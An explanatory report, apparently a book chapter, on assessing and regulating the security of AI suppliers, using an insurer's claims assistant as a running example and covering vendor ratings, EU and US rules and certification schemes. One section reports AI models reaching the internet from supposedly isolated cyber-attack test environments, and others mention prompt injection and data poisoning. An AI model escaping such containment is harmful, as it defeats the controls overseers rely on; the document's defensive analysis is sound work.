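Answering a questionnaire takes a supplier almost no effort. The answer commits the supplier to a statement, which helps in a later dispute, but the person who fills in the form may not know what the engineers do. VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* describes research into vendors' AI disclosures by DataGrail, a privacy-software company. DataGrail argued that its figures almost certainly undercount the exposure, since vendors may underreport and even honest ones can't foresee every use of their tools. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but its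 reasoning is sound. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) describes a similar problem in American healthcare, where vendors don't report AI-specific risks such as leakage of training data.

Documents are better evidence, provided they record what happened. A month of deletion logs shows that the deletion process ran, which a written policy does not. Certificates and audit reports also count as documents, but their value depends on what the auditor examined. Huang and colleagues point out that two assessors can read the same evidence differently, so they wrote a fixed rubric for each control, stating which file to inspect and what earns each score. An insurer with several assessors could use such rubrics without adopting the rest of their framework.

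The provider may offer an outside evaluator's report on the model itself. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety non-profit Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that such results mean much outside the settings tested. NPR also found that evaluators have no uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. The insurer should therefore ask who paid for the report and which version of the model it covers.

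An outside scan checks the supplier's internet-facing machines. It needs no cooperation from the supplier and can run every day, but it can't check deletion or anything else the supplier does internally.

A direct test can reveal problems that the other three miss. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and a decoy credential. Only the service should have seen them. Third parties opened some of the addresses and used the credentials, according to the security newsletter *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos concluded that attackers had broken into some providers and that some companies in inference marketplaces, which pass requests on to other firms' machines, had read customers' prompts without authorisation.

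The insurer could do the same on a small scale by mixing invented letters, each with its own web address, into its normal traffic. If somebody opens an address, the insurer can ask the provider why that address was opened. The cause may be harmless, such as an automatic filter that follows links. If nobody opens one, the insurer learns little, because a thief may have copied the letters and ignored the links.

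For the top group of suppliers, the insurer should get documents and run at least one test of its own. For the rest, a questionnaire and a scan are enough.

### Black Kite's scan of AI companies

Security rating companies scan the machines an organisation has visible from outside, give it a score, and sell that score to customers and insurers. Black Kite (2026), one of these companies, reported on 10 November that 34.2% of 18,160 companies with AI at the core of their product had at least one critical unpatched vulnerability. Nearly 10% had a flaw on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

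Most of this relies on version matching. Black Kite identifies which version of a program a server runs and looks up that version's known flaws. It doesn't test whether an attacker could use a flaw, and a supplier may have repaired the program without changing its version number. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's head of research, told Hinton that such a finding is "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole."

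Black Kite tested one flaw directly. Rapid Reset allows an attacker to overload a server, but only if the server has the HTTP/2 protocol switched on. Version matching had flagged 2,902 companies. Black Kite confirmed the exposure at 963 of them and found the feature off at 1,059. The other 880 sat behind delivery networks that prevented a check. Black Kite therefore confirmed about a third of the flags, or just under half of those it could check. The same rate can't be assumed for the 34.2% as a whole, because other flaws may not depend on a feature that an administrator can turn off, and Dikbiyik called Rapid Reset "the stricter case". But he described no similar check for the other flaws, so the true share of AI companies with an exploitable hole is unknown, though it is probably well below a third.

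The scan also found recently stolen employee logins at 6.8% of the companies. The rate was 19.9% among cloud providers, 13.9% among data and labelling companies, and 4.1% among developers of models and platforms. These rates suggest that the insurer's labelling firm, which came last in the ranking, is more likely to be a victim than a model developer, but company size explains much of the difference. Only 1.7% of companies with ten or fewer employees had stolen logins, against 60% of those with more than a thousand. Black Kite did not calculate rates per employee, so it is unclear whether large suppliers are more careless or just have more employees.

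Black Kite sells ratings based on such scans, and its report recommends continuous monitoring of suppliers, the service it offers. According to Dikbiyik, several cyber insurers use its data when they decide whom to cover, and some set a minimum score, though he did not name them. Black Kite's commercial interest is a reason to use a rating as a source of questions for the supplier. Dikbiyik himself calls a stolen login "a question to put to the supplier, not proof of a breach". The commercial interest doesn't make the counts wrong, and Black Kite did publish the test that cast doubt on its own flags.

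### Whether assessments predict breaches

A rating is more useful if badly rated companies suffer more breaches. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 paper by Yang Liu and colleagues, tested something close to this. They trained a classifier on more than a thousand reported incidents, using 258 features that an outsider can measure about an organisation's network, such as badly configured servers and addresses that send spam. The classifier identified 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not.

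Most of the suppliers a buyer flagged this way would be false alarms, because most suppliers have no breach in a given year. If 1,000 suppliers each had a 3% yearly chance of a breach, about 30 would have one. At those rates, the classifier would flag 27 of them, along with 97 of the other 970, so only 22% of the 124 flagged suppliers would have a breach. A flag raises the chance of a breach about sevenfold, which is a good reason to look harder at a supplier, but an insurer that dropped every flagged supplier would be wrong nearly four times out of five. The study also predates today's attacks on packages and credentials, and commercial ratings use their own formulas.

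Questionnaires are harder to study because suppliers answer them in confidence. Huang and colleagues say their evidence-based scores measure how feasible an attack is and do not forecast incidents. The insurer can't tell from its own records whether good assessments predict fewer breaches either, because with 40 suppliers and a 3% yearly breach rate it would see about one breach a year. Cyber insurers could, because they hold both ratings and claims for thousands of companies. Until they publish a comparison of the two, the insurer should treat a good assessment as a reason for some confidence and still plan for a breach at the supplier.

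### Irregular, a supplier to four AI laboratories

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, supplies AI laboratories with hosted environments for testing how well their models can attack computer systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had reached the internet during such tests when they should not have been able to. All three named Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relayed CNBC's reporting. Google was the last to disclose a case. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described the four cases as a single issue and said it had told all four companies in late July.

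Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the cause was isolation controls that had not been configured for these tests, and the company corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg interview.

An ordinary assessment would probably not have found this. Irregular would have truthfully answered yes if asked on a form whether it had isolation controls, and an outside scan can't see the settings of a test environment. Testers would have found the problem by trying to connect to an outside address from inside the environment before each run, and stopping if the connection succeeded. The customers could have insisted on this check or done it themselves. StartupCafe reports that some specialists thought commentators had exaggerated the episode, because the models were doing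 the attack tasks they had been given. Even so, if real systems were not part of the test, somebody should have been watching outgoing traffic and stopped the run at once.

The insurer's scoring scheme would also have handled Irregular badly, because it measures only the harm that a supplier can do to its customer, and in this case the models got into other people's systems. A buyer whose AI system can act on the outside world needs a fourth column for harm to third parties. The claims assistant only drafts recommendations, so it would score 0 in that column today, but higher if the insurer let it send emails or make payments.

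Irregular would certainly have scored 3 for difficulty of replacement. Sandeep Bhimireddy, who runs the start-up Von AI, counted it among the few organisations with the skill for this work, along with the non-profit METR and Apollo Research, according to 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the CNBC report. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it. That decision is defensible, because a firm that has just had a public failure and corrected it may be safer than an untried one, and dropping Irregular would have left the laboratories with less outside testing. Assessing a scarce specialist therefore rarely ends in rejection, and its practical value lies in the conditions the customer attaches, such as the check before each run.

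The case also shows that companies sharing a supplier cannot assume their problems will be independent. Four companies with large security teams had the same problem at the same time, and each could see only its own part. Anthropic says it noticed the possible internet access in its own data and notified Irregular, while Meta learned of its case from Irregular. Customers should therefore ask a specialist to tell them about problems at other customers that arise from a shared set-up.

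### Deciding, recording and reassessing

After the assessment, the insurer has roughly the choices that NIST lists: avoid the risk by not using the supplier, reduce it, transfer or share part of it (through insurance, for example), or accept what is left. The insurer controls what it sends the supplier, so it usually reduces the risk by changing that, and less often by changing the supplier itself. If the labelling firm can't show how it protects photographs, the insurer can blur the number plates before sending the photographs.

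The record of each remaining risk should be short and specific. An entry for the inference provider might read: "Provider will not name its cloud company. We can't tell whether our backup provider shares it. Accepted by the head of claims until the contract renewal in June; until then, staff practise working without the assistant once a quarter." The entry names the head of claims because she will bear the consequences, and a security officer who accepts the risk on her behalf may not know how a week without the assistant would affect her department. The end date means somebody has to review the decision.

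Many organisations never reassess their suppliers. When the webinar's organisers asked attendees when they had last reassessed their longest-standing critical vendor, 45% answered "Not sure", the most common response, and another 15% said more than three years ago. The poll is weak evidence, since the attendees chose to come and the event's sponsor, Copla, sells software for managing vendors. But organisations often miss reassessments because buying a product triggers the first assessment and nothing prompts them to do another.

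News of breaches is a poor substitute for assessing suppliers. Black Kite's *Third Party Breach Report 2026* (2026) examined 136 breaches at suppliers. The median time to detect the attack was 10 days, but the public learned of it after 117 days on average. A customer that relies on the press could keep sending data to a compromised supplier for months.

Želvytė recommends assessing critical vendors at least once a year. AI suppliers change too much between annual reviews for that to be enough, so the insurer should also reassess whenever a supplier changes its model, adds an AI feature, replaces an important sub-supplier, has an incident or gets a new owner. For example, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor put the tool's supply of OpenAI models in doubt within weeks. The insurer should also reassess when it changes how it uses a product. If it lets the document connector read claims files as well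 as policy documents, the connector's data score rises from 1 to 3, and under the insurer's rule the connector's maker moves into the top group that day.

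## Minimum security standards required by law and contract

The result of the insurer's assessment depends on what the insurer thought to ask and how much the supplier wanted the contract. A minimum standard is a list of requirements written once for all suppliers of a certain kind. Like a shared questionnaire, it saves suppliers from satisfying each customer separately, and it shows customers what a careful supplier does. It can't replace the assessment, because it doesn't account for the customer's circumstances. An inference provider could meet every requirement and still be a poor choice for an insurer that can't operate for a day without its service.

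Minimum standards differ in who enforces them. No one enforces a voluntary baseline, though customers can use one as a checklist. A condition of purchase binds any supplier that signs the contract, and the customer enforces it by withholding payment or leaving. A legal duty binds every company it covers, whether or not a customer asks for it, and a regulator enforces it.

A voluntary standard becomes a condition of purchase when a buyer writes it into a contract, and large buyers can do this for a whole market. In October 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its buyers standard contract language on "unbiased" AI. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to answer a notice that a model's output breaks the rules, and that the guidance also covers subcontractors.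 Those rules concern political neutrality, but a buyer can impose security requirements in the same way.

### The European baseline, EN 304 223

The most complete voluntary baseline for AI is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), published by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology. It contains 13 principles for the five stages of a system's life.

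| Stage | Principles | Example from the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Staff learn that a customer's letter may contain instructions meant for the model |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | The insurer can restore the last version that worked |
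| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Claims handlers learn where the letters go and who can read them |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Somebody notices if payouts for water damage creep up |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | The contractor deletes the photographs when its work ends |

Each principle has several provisions. Those that use "shall" are requirements and those that use "should" are recommendations, so a company can ignore a recommendation and still claim to meet the standard.

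ETSI assigns the provisions to roles, and one organisation can have more than one role. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their own infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. The insurer is a developer, a system operator and a data custodian. Its contractor is a developer, and the claims handlers are end-users.

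The fifth role, affected entities, covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. A customer whose claim the assistant helps to reject is directly affected but doesn't use the system, so on a literal reading she has no role. This is probably a drafting slip, and the insurer would be wise to treat its customers as affected entities anyway.

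### What EN 304 223 requires on the supply chain

Principle 7 has six provisions, all of them requirements.

| Requirement | Who must meet it | In the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Follow secure software supply-chain processes | Developers and operators | Rules for installing and updating the gateway library |
| Justify in writing any use of a model or component that is poorly documented or secured | Operators | A note on why the insurer chose an image model whose training data nobody has listed |
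| Assess the risks of such a component and add controls | Developers and operators | The image model runs on a machine with no internet access |
| Share that documentation with end-users in an accessible form | Operators | Claims handlers get a page on the model's known gaps |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Developers and operators | The insurer repeats the published tests and adds old claims of its own |
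| Tell end-users before updating a model | Operators | Handlers know in advance that the drafts may change on Monday |

The written justification is the most useful of these requirements. Most organisations use some component they can't properly check, and ETSI allows this if they record the reason (its example is that no other supplier exists) and reduce the risk. The requirement to follow secure processes is much weaker because ETSI doesn't define those processes there and only refers to other documents, including CISA's material on SBOMs.

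Several provisions under other principles also concern suppliers. Developers and operators must assess the AI-specific risks of an external component before using it, and carry out due diligence before working with an external provider. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they release and document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. ETSI recommends recording at least the address and the time of collection, so that a developer that hears of a poisoned source can check whether its model was trained on data from it.

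The provisions that would extend the standard along the supply chain are only recommendations. A customer *should* ensure that its provider follows the standard, *should* get assurance that an outside company can handle the risks it is responsible for, and *should* have cloud contracts that support compliance. The inference provider could therefore meet EN 304 223 while renting machines from a cloud company that does not follow it. The insurer can close this gap in its own contract by replacing "should" with "shall" in those provisions.

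### The UK code and the missing test method

EN 304 223 began as the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the approval procedure gathered comments through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. The British government planned to update its code to match the standard, according to a notice on Wired-Gov. A British supplier can therefore work from EN 304 223 with little need to consult the code.

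National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. Adoption doesn't make it law. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directives or regulations. EU law often lets a company show compliance by following a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has requested and cited for that purpose. For the AI Act, experts at two other standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those standards. ETSI has mapped EN 304 223 to the AI Act and expects it to help companies comply, but following it does not by itself create a legal presumption of compliance.

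A supplier's claim to follow the standard also means little without a common test method. ETSI cites a companion specification, TS 104 216, as the guide to evaluating systems against EN 304 223, but the Wired-Gov notice described the specification as still in development after the standard had come out. Without it, two assessors could reasonably disagree on whether a supplier has "secure software supply chain processes". The insurer should ask for evidence for each provision and treat a bare statement of compliance as unverified.

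### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. They also include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

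Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, its provider (the company that develops it and puts it into service under its own name) must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The law therefore makes the provider responsible for a backdoor in a model it got from somebody else.

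To help providers meet this duty, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if they release their models under an open licence.

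Article 25 also turns a customer into a provider if the customer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the insurer bought a general chatbot and used it to set health-insurance premiums, the insurer would take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker would have to cooperate, which under the 2026 amendments means handing over enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But a maker that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system has none of these duties. Makers of general-purpose products have an obvious reason to include this restriction in their terms, so the insurer should check for it before building on their products.

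Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The company that made the model must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, test the model against attacks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on the postponed dates. If the insurer's inference provider only runs another company's model, Article 55 doesn't require it to protect the machines that process the insurer's letters.

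### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It regulates how manufacturers build and maintain these products, whether or not they contain AI. As adopted, its product requirements apply from 11 December 2027, while the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities started in September 2026.

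A manufacturer must deliver its product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must protect the product against unauthorised access and tampering, and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. It must also produce an SBOM that covers at least the top-level dependencies. CISA and its partners now recommend broader coverage, and the difference is large for an AI product because most of its packages are indirect dependencies.

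The Act also requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence when it builds components from others into its products, including free components. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has written. Volunteers who publish software without commercial activity have no duties under the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use have only light duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with authorities.

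The Act mostly excludes hosted services, but it covers remote processing that a product needs to work. It would cover the document connector if its maker sold a program that ran on the insurer's machines and relied on the maker's servers, but probably not if the insurer only called a web service.

To avoid duplicate work, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A further provision to align the two laws became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The April 2025 work programme of CEN, CENELEC and ETSI (2025) set a deadline of 30 August 2026 for the main detailed standard, which would leave manufacturers only a little over 15 months to apply it even if the writers kept to schedule.

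### NIS2 and the British bill

NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services, regulates medium-sized and large organisations as users of technology in sectors such as energy, health, banking, cloud computing and data centres. Article 21 requires them to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers, and to consider each supplier's particular weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. An implementing regulation also requires cloud companies and some other digital services to have a written supply-chain security policy and an up-to-date directory of suppliers.

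EU member states had to write the NIS2 directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late, so the exact rules and the regulator depend on the country. The directive's supply-chain requirement covers only direct suppliers, so a cloud company has to examine the firm that supplies its administration software but does not have to trace the software packages that firm uses.

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in the House of Commons in November 2025. It would extend the existing 2018 rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Regulators could also designate a supplier as critical if its failure would seriously disrupt an essential service, putting some firms under direct supervision that no customer could impose alone. Much of the bill depends on later regulations, so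 not all of it would take effect as soon as Parliament passed it. A buyer should check which parts are in force before relying on them.

### American defence procurement

The US has no general law of this kind, and its strictest requirements apply to AI companies through defence contracts. The annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, has three relevant sections.

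Section 1512 of the FY2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, lists the threats the policy must address, including model tampering, supply-chain attacks and model files that contain malicious code. The department also had to send Congress a report by 31 August 2026 on its current practices and on the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from countries of concern.

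Section 1513 affects suppliers more directly. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must write a security framework for the AI it buys and then change its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must address counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It applies to the whole life of a system and covers source code, model weights, training data and the software that tests the system. The most capable systems get the strictest requirements, with protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development.

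Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. The section only required a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, noted that the date had passed and argued that the substance of the framework matters more than the update. The update goes to congressional committees, and the law doesn't require the department to publish it, so suppliers can't rely on it for planning.

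Since then, the trend has been towards lighter rules. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build the framework onto its existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). But on 13 July the Department of War (2026) suspended CMMC's second phase and began a review, leaving the self-assessments in place. Part of what the framework was meant to build on is therefore suspended for now.

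Section 1532 is the simplest of the three because it bans products instead of setting a standard. It prohibits the department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban extends to AI that contractors use while performing a contract. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) warns that it may also cover AI from a company in which High Flyer indirectly owns 20%. Freshfields expects that even subcontractors will have to certify compliance, and a false certificate can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government.

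The ban depends on who developed an AI system, which is hard for contractors to check when one model is built from another. Cursor, an American company, made Composer 2 by further training a Chinese model, and it isn't obvious who counts as the developer. A contractor whose programmers use such a model needs to know which models it was built from and should get the customer's written answer on whether the ban applies.

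Congress may add reporting duties. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require large AI contractors to disclose their security practices and who can access their model weights, and to recertify this information at least every 90 days. Contractors would have 72 hours to report serious incidents, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would apply to contractors with defence AI contracts totalling at least $100 million if they, or the company whose model they use, met a threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending over three years. A small firm that builds on a large laboratory's model could therefore be covered if its contracts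 were big enough. The House's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Both were proposals when these articles appeared.

### NIST's controls for AI

The Pentagon's framework must draw on NIST's Special Publication 800 series where feasible. The main catalogue in that series, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand security controls, such as limiting who can change a system or checking where components come from. Federal agencies must choose controls from it, while companies can use it voluntarily.

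In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST planned overlays for five situations: using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents, and developing AI models. The claims assistant needs the first three. In December 2025 NIST also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which links AI risks to its general cybersecurity framework.

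Overlays are more specific than EN 304 223. The ETSI standard requires an operator to restrict an AI system's permissions on other systems to what the work needs, while an overlay can name the control for each kind of permission and specify what an assessor should examine. Overlays are also longer and assume that the reader knows the catalogue, so a labelling firm of 20 people will find the 16-page ETSI standard easier to use. ETSI has mapped its requirements to NIST's profile, so a supplier can reuse much of the same evidence, which makes the choice of baseline less important.

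### What this means for the insurer

Suppose the insurer is based in the EU and handles claims for cars and houses. Its assistant does not assess or price life or health insurance, so the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply. NIS2 doesn't list insurers, but DORA, the EU's law on technology risk in finance, covers them and prescribes many of the terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. The table shows who else the law binds.

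| Supplier | Rules that bind it | What the insurer has to arrange itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | NIS2, if it counts as a cloud service and is big enough | Notice of model changes, limits on keeping letters, the relevant parts of EN 304 223 |
| Maker of the language model | AI Act, Article 55, if the model is large enough | Documentation, which it can get only through the inference provider |
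| Agent framework's maker | Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, if it supplies the framework commercially | Security updates and an SBOM until then |
| Document connector's maker | Perhaps the Cyber Resilience Act, depending on how it delivers the product | Version numbers and notice of new AI features |
| Image-model contractor and labelling firm | Data protection law for photographs that identify people | Hashes, the origin of the data, deletion at the end |
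| Gateway library's volunteers | None of these | Everything; they have no contract with the insurer |

The rightmost column is long because most of the rules regulate the makers of products or the operators of essential services, and the insurer's suppliers are often neither. The law also protects the insurer least at the gateway library, where its ranking found the most dangerous access. If the insurer later used the assistant to price health policies, Article 25 would entitle it to written agreements with most of these suppliers, but still not with the volunteers.

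### Arguments for and against a legal minimum

Buyers find a supplier's security hard to judge, so a firm that neglects it can offer a lower price and win the contract. A minimum standard that binds every supplier removes part of that advantage. It also protects customers who are too small to negotiate, and spares suppliers from answering the same questions for each customer. ETSI says its standard lowers businesses' compliance costs but gives no figures. The saving depends on customers accepting the standard in place of their own questionnaires, so there is none if the insurer requires EN 304 223 and still sends its 200 questions.

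The main objection to minimum standards is cost. If following a standard costs €40,000 a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with €1 million in revenue and 0.04% for one with €100 million. Some evidence comes from the American defence industry. Help Net Security's *Half the defense base still builds security around compliance* (2026) reports a poll of nearly 900 people at a summit run by Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software. Of those polled, 51% called the cost of preparing for and passing a CMMC assessment prohibitive, and almost as many complained that assessors were inconsistent. The organisers didn't ask about company size, so the poll can't show whether small suppliers suffer most, and people who attend a compliance summit may not be typical.

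The Pentagon's decision in July matters more because few buyers have as much power over their suppliers. According to Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026), the Pentagon called the CMMC programme "structurally incompatible" with its need to bring in more companies and cited the administrative burden. But it suspended only the outside audits, and kept the requirements and self-assessments. This is evidence that proving compliance to an outsider is expensive, but much weaker evidence against having minimum standards at all.

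Exempting small companies would lower the cost but leave a gap for attackers. Help Net Security quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, as saying "the adversary doesn't care about your headcount". In the Secureframe poll, about a third of respondents had none of the usual software supply-chain practices, such as a secure development policy. A shorter list of requirements for small suppliers works better than an exemption. The insurer could ask the labelling firm to limit who sees the photographs, record where each batch came from, send a hash with every delivery and report a break-in promptly, all of which a small firm can afford.

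Standards also become outdated, and some take years to come into force. CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before most of them had applied. EN 304 223 has no provision specifically on agents that install tools while they run, although its general rules on inventories and permissions cover them. General rules like these stay relevant longer than a list of current attacks, but they leave assessors more to interpret. Legislators can put the general duty in the law and the technical detail in standards that experts can revise, as the EU does. The detail can then arrive too late for companies to prepare, which is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk duties.

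Unpaid maintainers are the hardest case, and the critics are largely right about them. Fining the gateway library's volunteers would probably drive them to abandon it, so the EU sensibly exempts them and puts the duty on the companies that build their work into products. The rule that manufacturers must share fixes may also help the volunteers. But this approach doesn't help an insurer that installs the package directly from PyPI for its own use, because the insurer sells no product. The insurer has to do the manufacturer's due diligence itself, though the law doesn't require it to. The cheapest way to help the maintainers is to pay them, or lend them an engineer, to sign releases and protect the accounts that publish them.

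## Certifying suppliers and accrediting the certifiers

The inference provider can tell the insurer that it meets a standard (self-declaration), or it can pay an independent body to examine it and confirm the claim (certification). In accreditation, an authority examines the certifying body and confirms that it is competent to certify others. Strictly, "accredited" describes the certifying body, though people often use it for any supplier with a certificate.

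### The chain of trust

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has the clearest chain of oversight. A supplier hires a certification body to audit it. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, has reviewed the certification body's staff and methods and observes some of its audits. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another, so a buyer in Britain can rely on a certificate from Germany. ISO writes the standard but does not certify suppliers. Unaccredited companies can sell ISO 27001 certificates, so a buyer should check that a certificate carries an accreditation mark.

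Under SOC 2, the usual American scheme, an accounting firm examines the supplier and writes a report under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). State boards license the firm, and other accountants periodically review a sample of its work. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a company called IASME run Cyber Essentials, a scheme for basic protection, and IASME licenses the certification bodies. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the British technology ministry (DSIT), counts more than 340 of these bodies and 900 assessors.

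In all three schemes the supplier chooses and pays its assessor, so a strict assessor can lose clients to a lenient one. Accreditation and licensing counter this because the authority can stop a careless assessor from working. But the authority checks only a sample of the assessments, each of which covers only a sample of the supplier's records.

### Reading a certificate

Suppose the inference provider sends the insurer a SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report covers only whether the supplier had suitable controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. The provider's report is Type 2, and the insurer's assessor checks it in this order:

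1. **Issuer.** She looks up the accounting firm in the state's licence register. For an ISO certificate she would check the certification body with its accreditation body, and for Cyber Essentials she would use the scheme's public certificate search.
2. **Scope.** The report covers the provider's customer portal and its billing platform. The servers that run the language model are missing, so the report is no evidence about the machines that process customers' letters.
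3. **Period.** The tests ran from January to June. It is now December, and the provider moved to a new data centre in August.
4. **Opinion and exceptions.** The accountants gave a favourable opinion overall but found that 3 of 25 sampled employees who had left still had working accounts a week later.
5. **Sub-suppliers.** The report excludes the provider's cloud company, which the accountants call a carve-out. The insurer needs a separate report for that company.
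6. **Customer's duties.** The provider's controls assume that customers replace their access keys regularly, which the insurer has never done.

The scope of an assessment is easy to miss because the report has the company's name on its cover and lists the assessed systems several pages in. A supplier can hold a valid certificate for its office network and advertise it next to an AI service that no assessor has examined. The insurer should ask the provider for a report that covers the model-serving machines, or for a date by which it will have one.

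Exceptions shouldn't alarm the buyer, because they show that the accountants checked. A sample with no exceptions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 12% of the provider's former employees kept their accounts, the accountants would have about a 4% chance (0.88^25) of finding none of these accounts in a sample of 25 former employees. If 5% kept them, the chance would be about 28%.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, recommends asking what has changed since the report and whether the auditor has a conflict of interest. It also treats a finding of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations as suspicious.

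### The main schemes compared

The costs below are rough market prices, and they vary a lot with the size of the supplier.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who assesses | How often | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Five basic technical controls, through a questionnaire | A certification body reviews the supplier's own answers | Every year | Hundreds of pounds |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | The same controls, tested on a sample of machines | A certification body | Every year | Thousands of pounds |
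| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the supplier's controls worked over a period | A licensed accounting firm | Usually every year | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the supplier manages security risks | A certification body, preferably accredited | Full audit every three years, smaller ones in between | Thousands to tens of thousands of pounds |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the supplier manages its AI, including data, impact assessments and its own suppliers | A certification body, preferably accredited for this standard | As for ISO/IEC 27001 | Similar |
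| CMMC, Phase 1 | Protection of US defence information | The contractor itself | Every year or every three years, depending on the level | Staff time |
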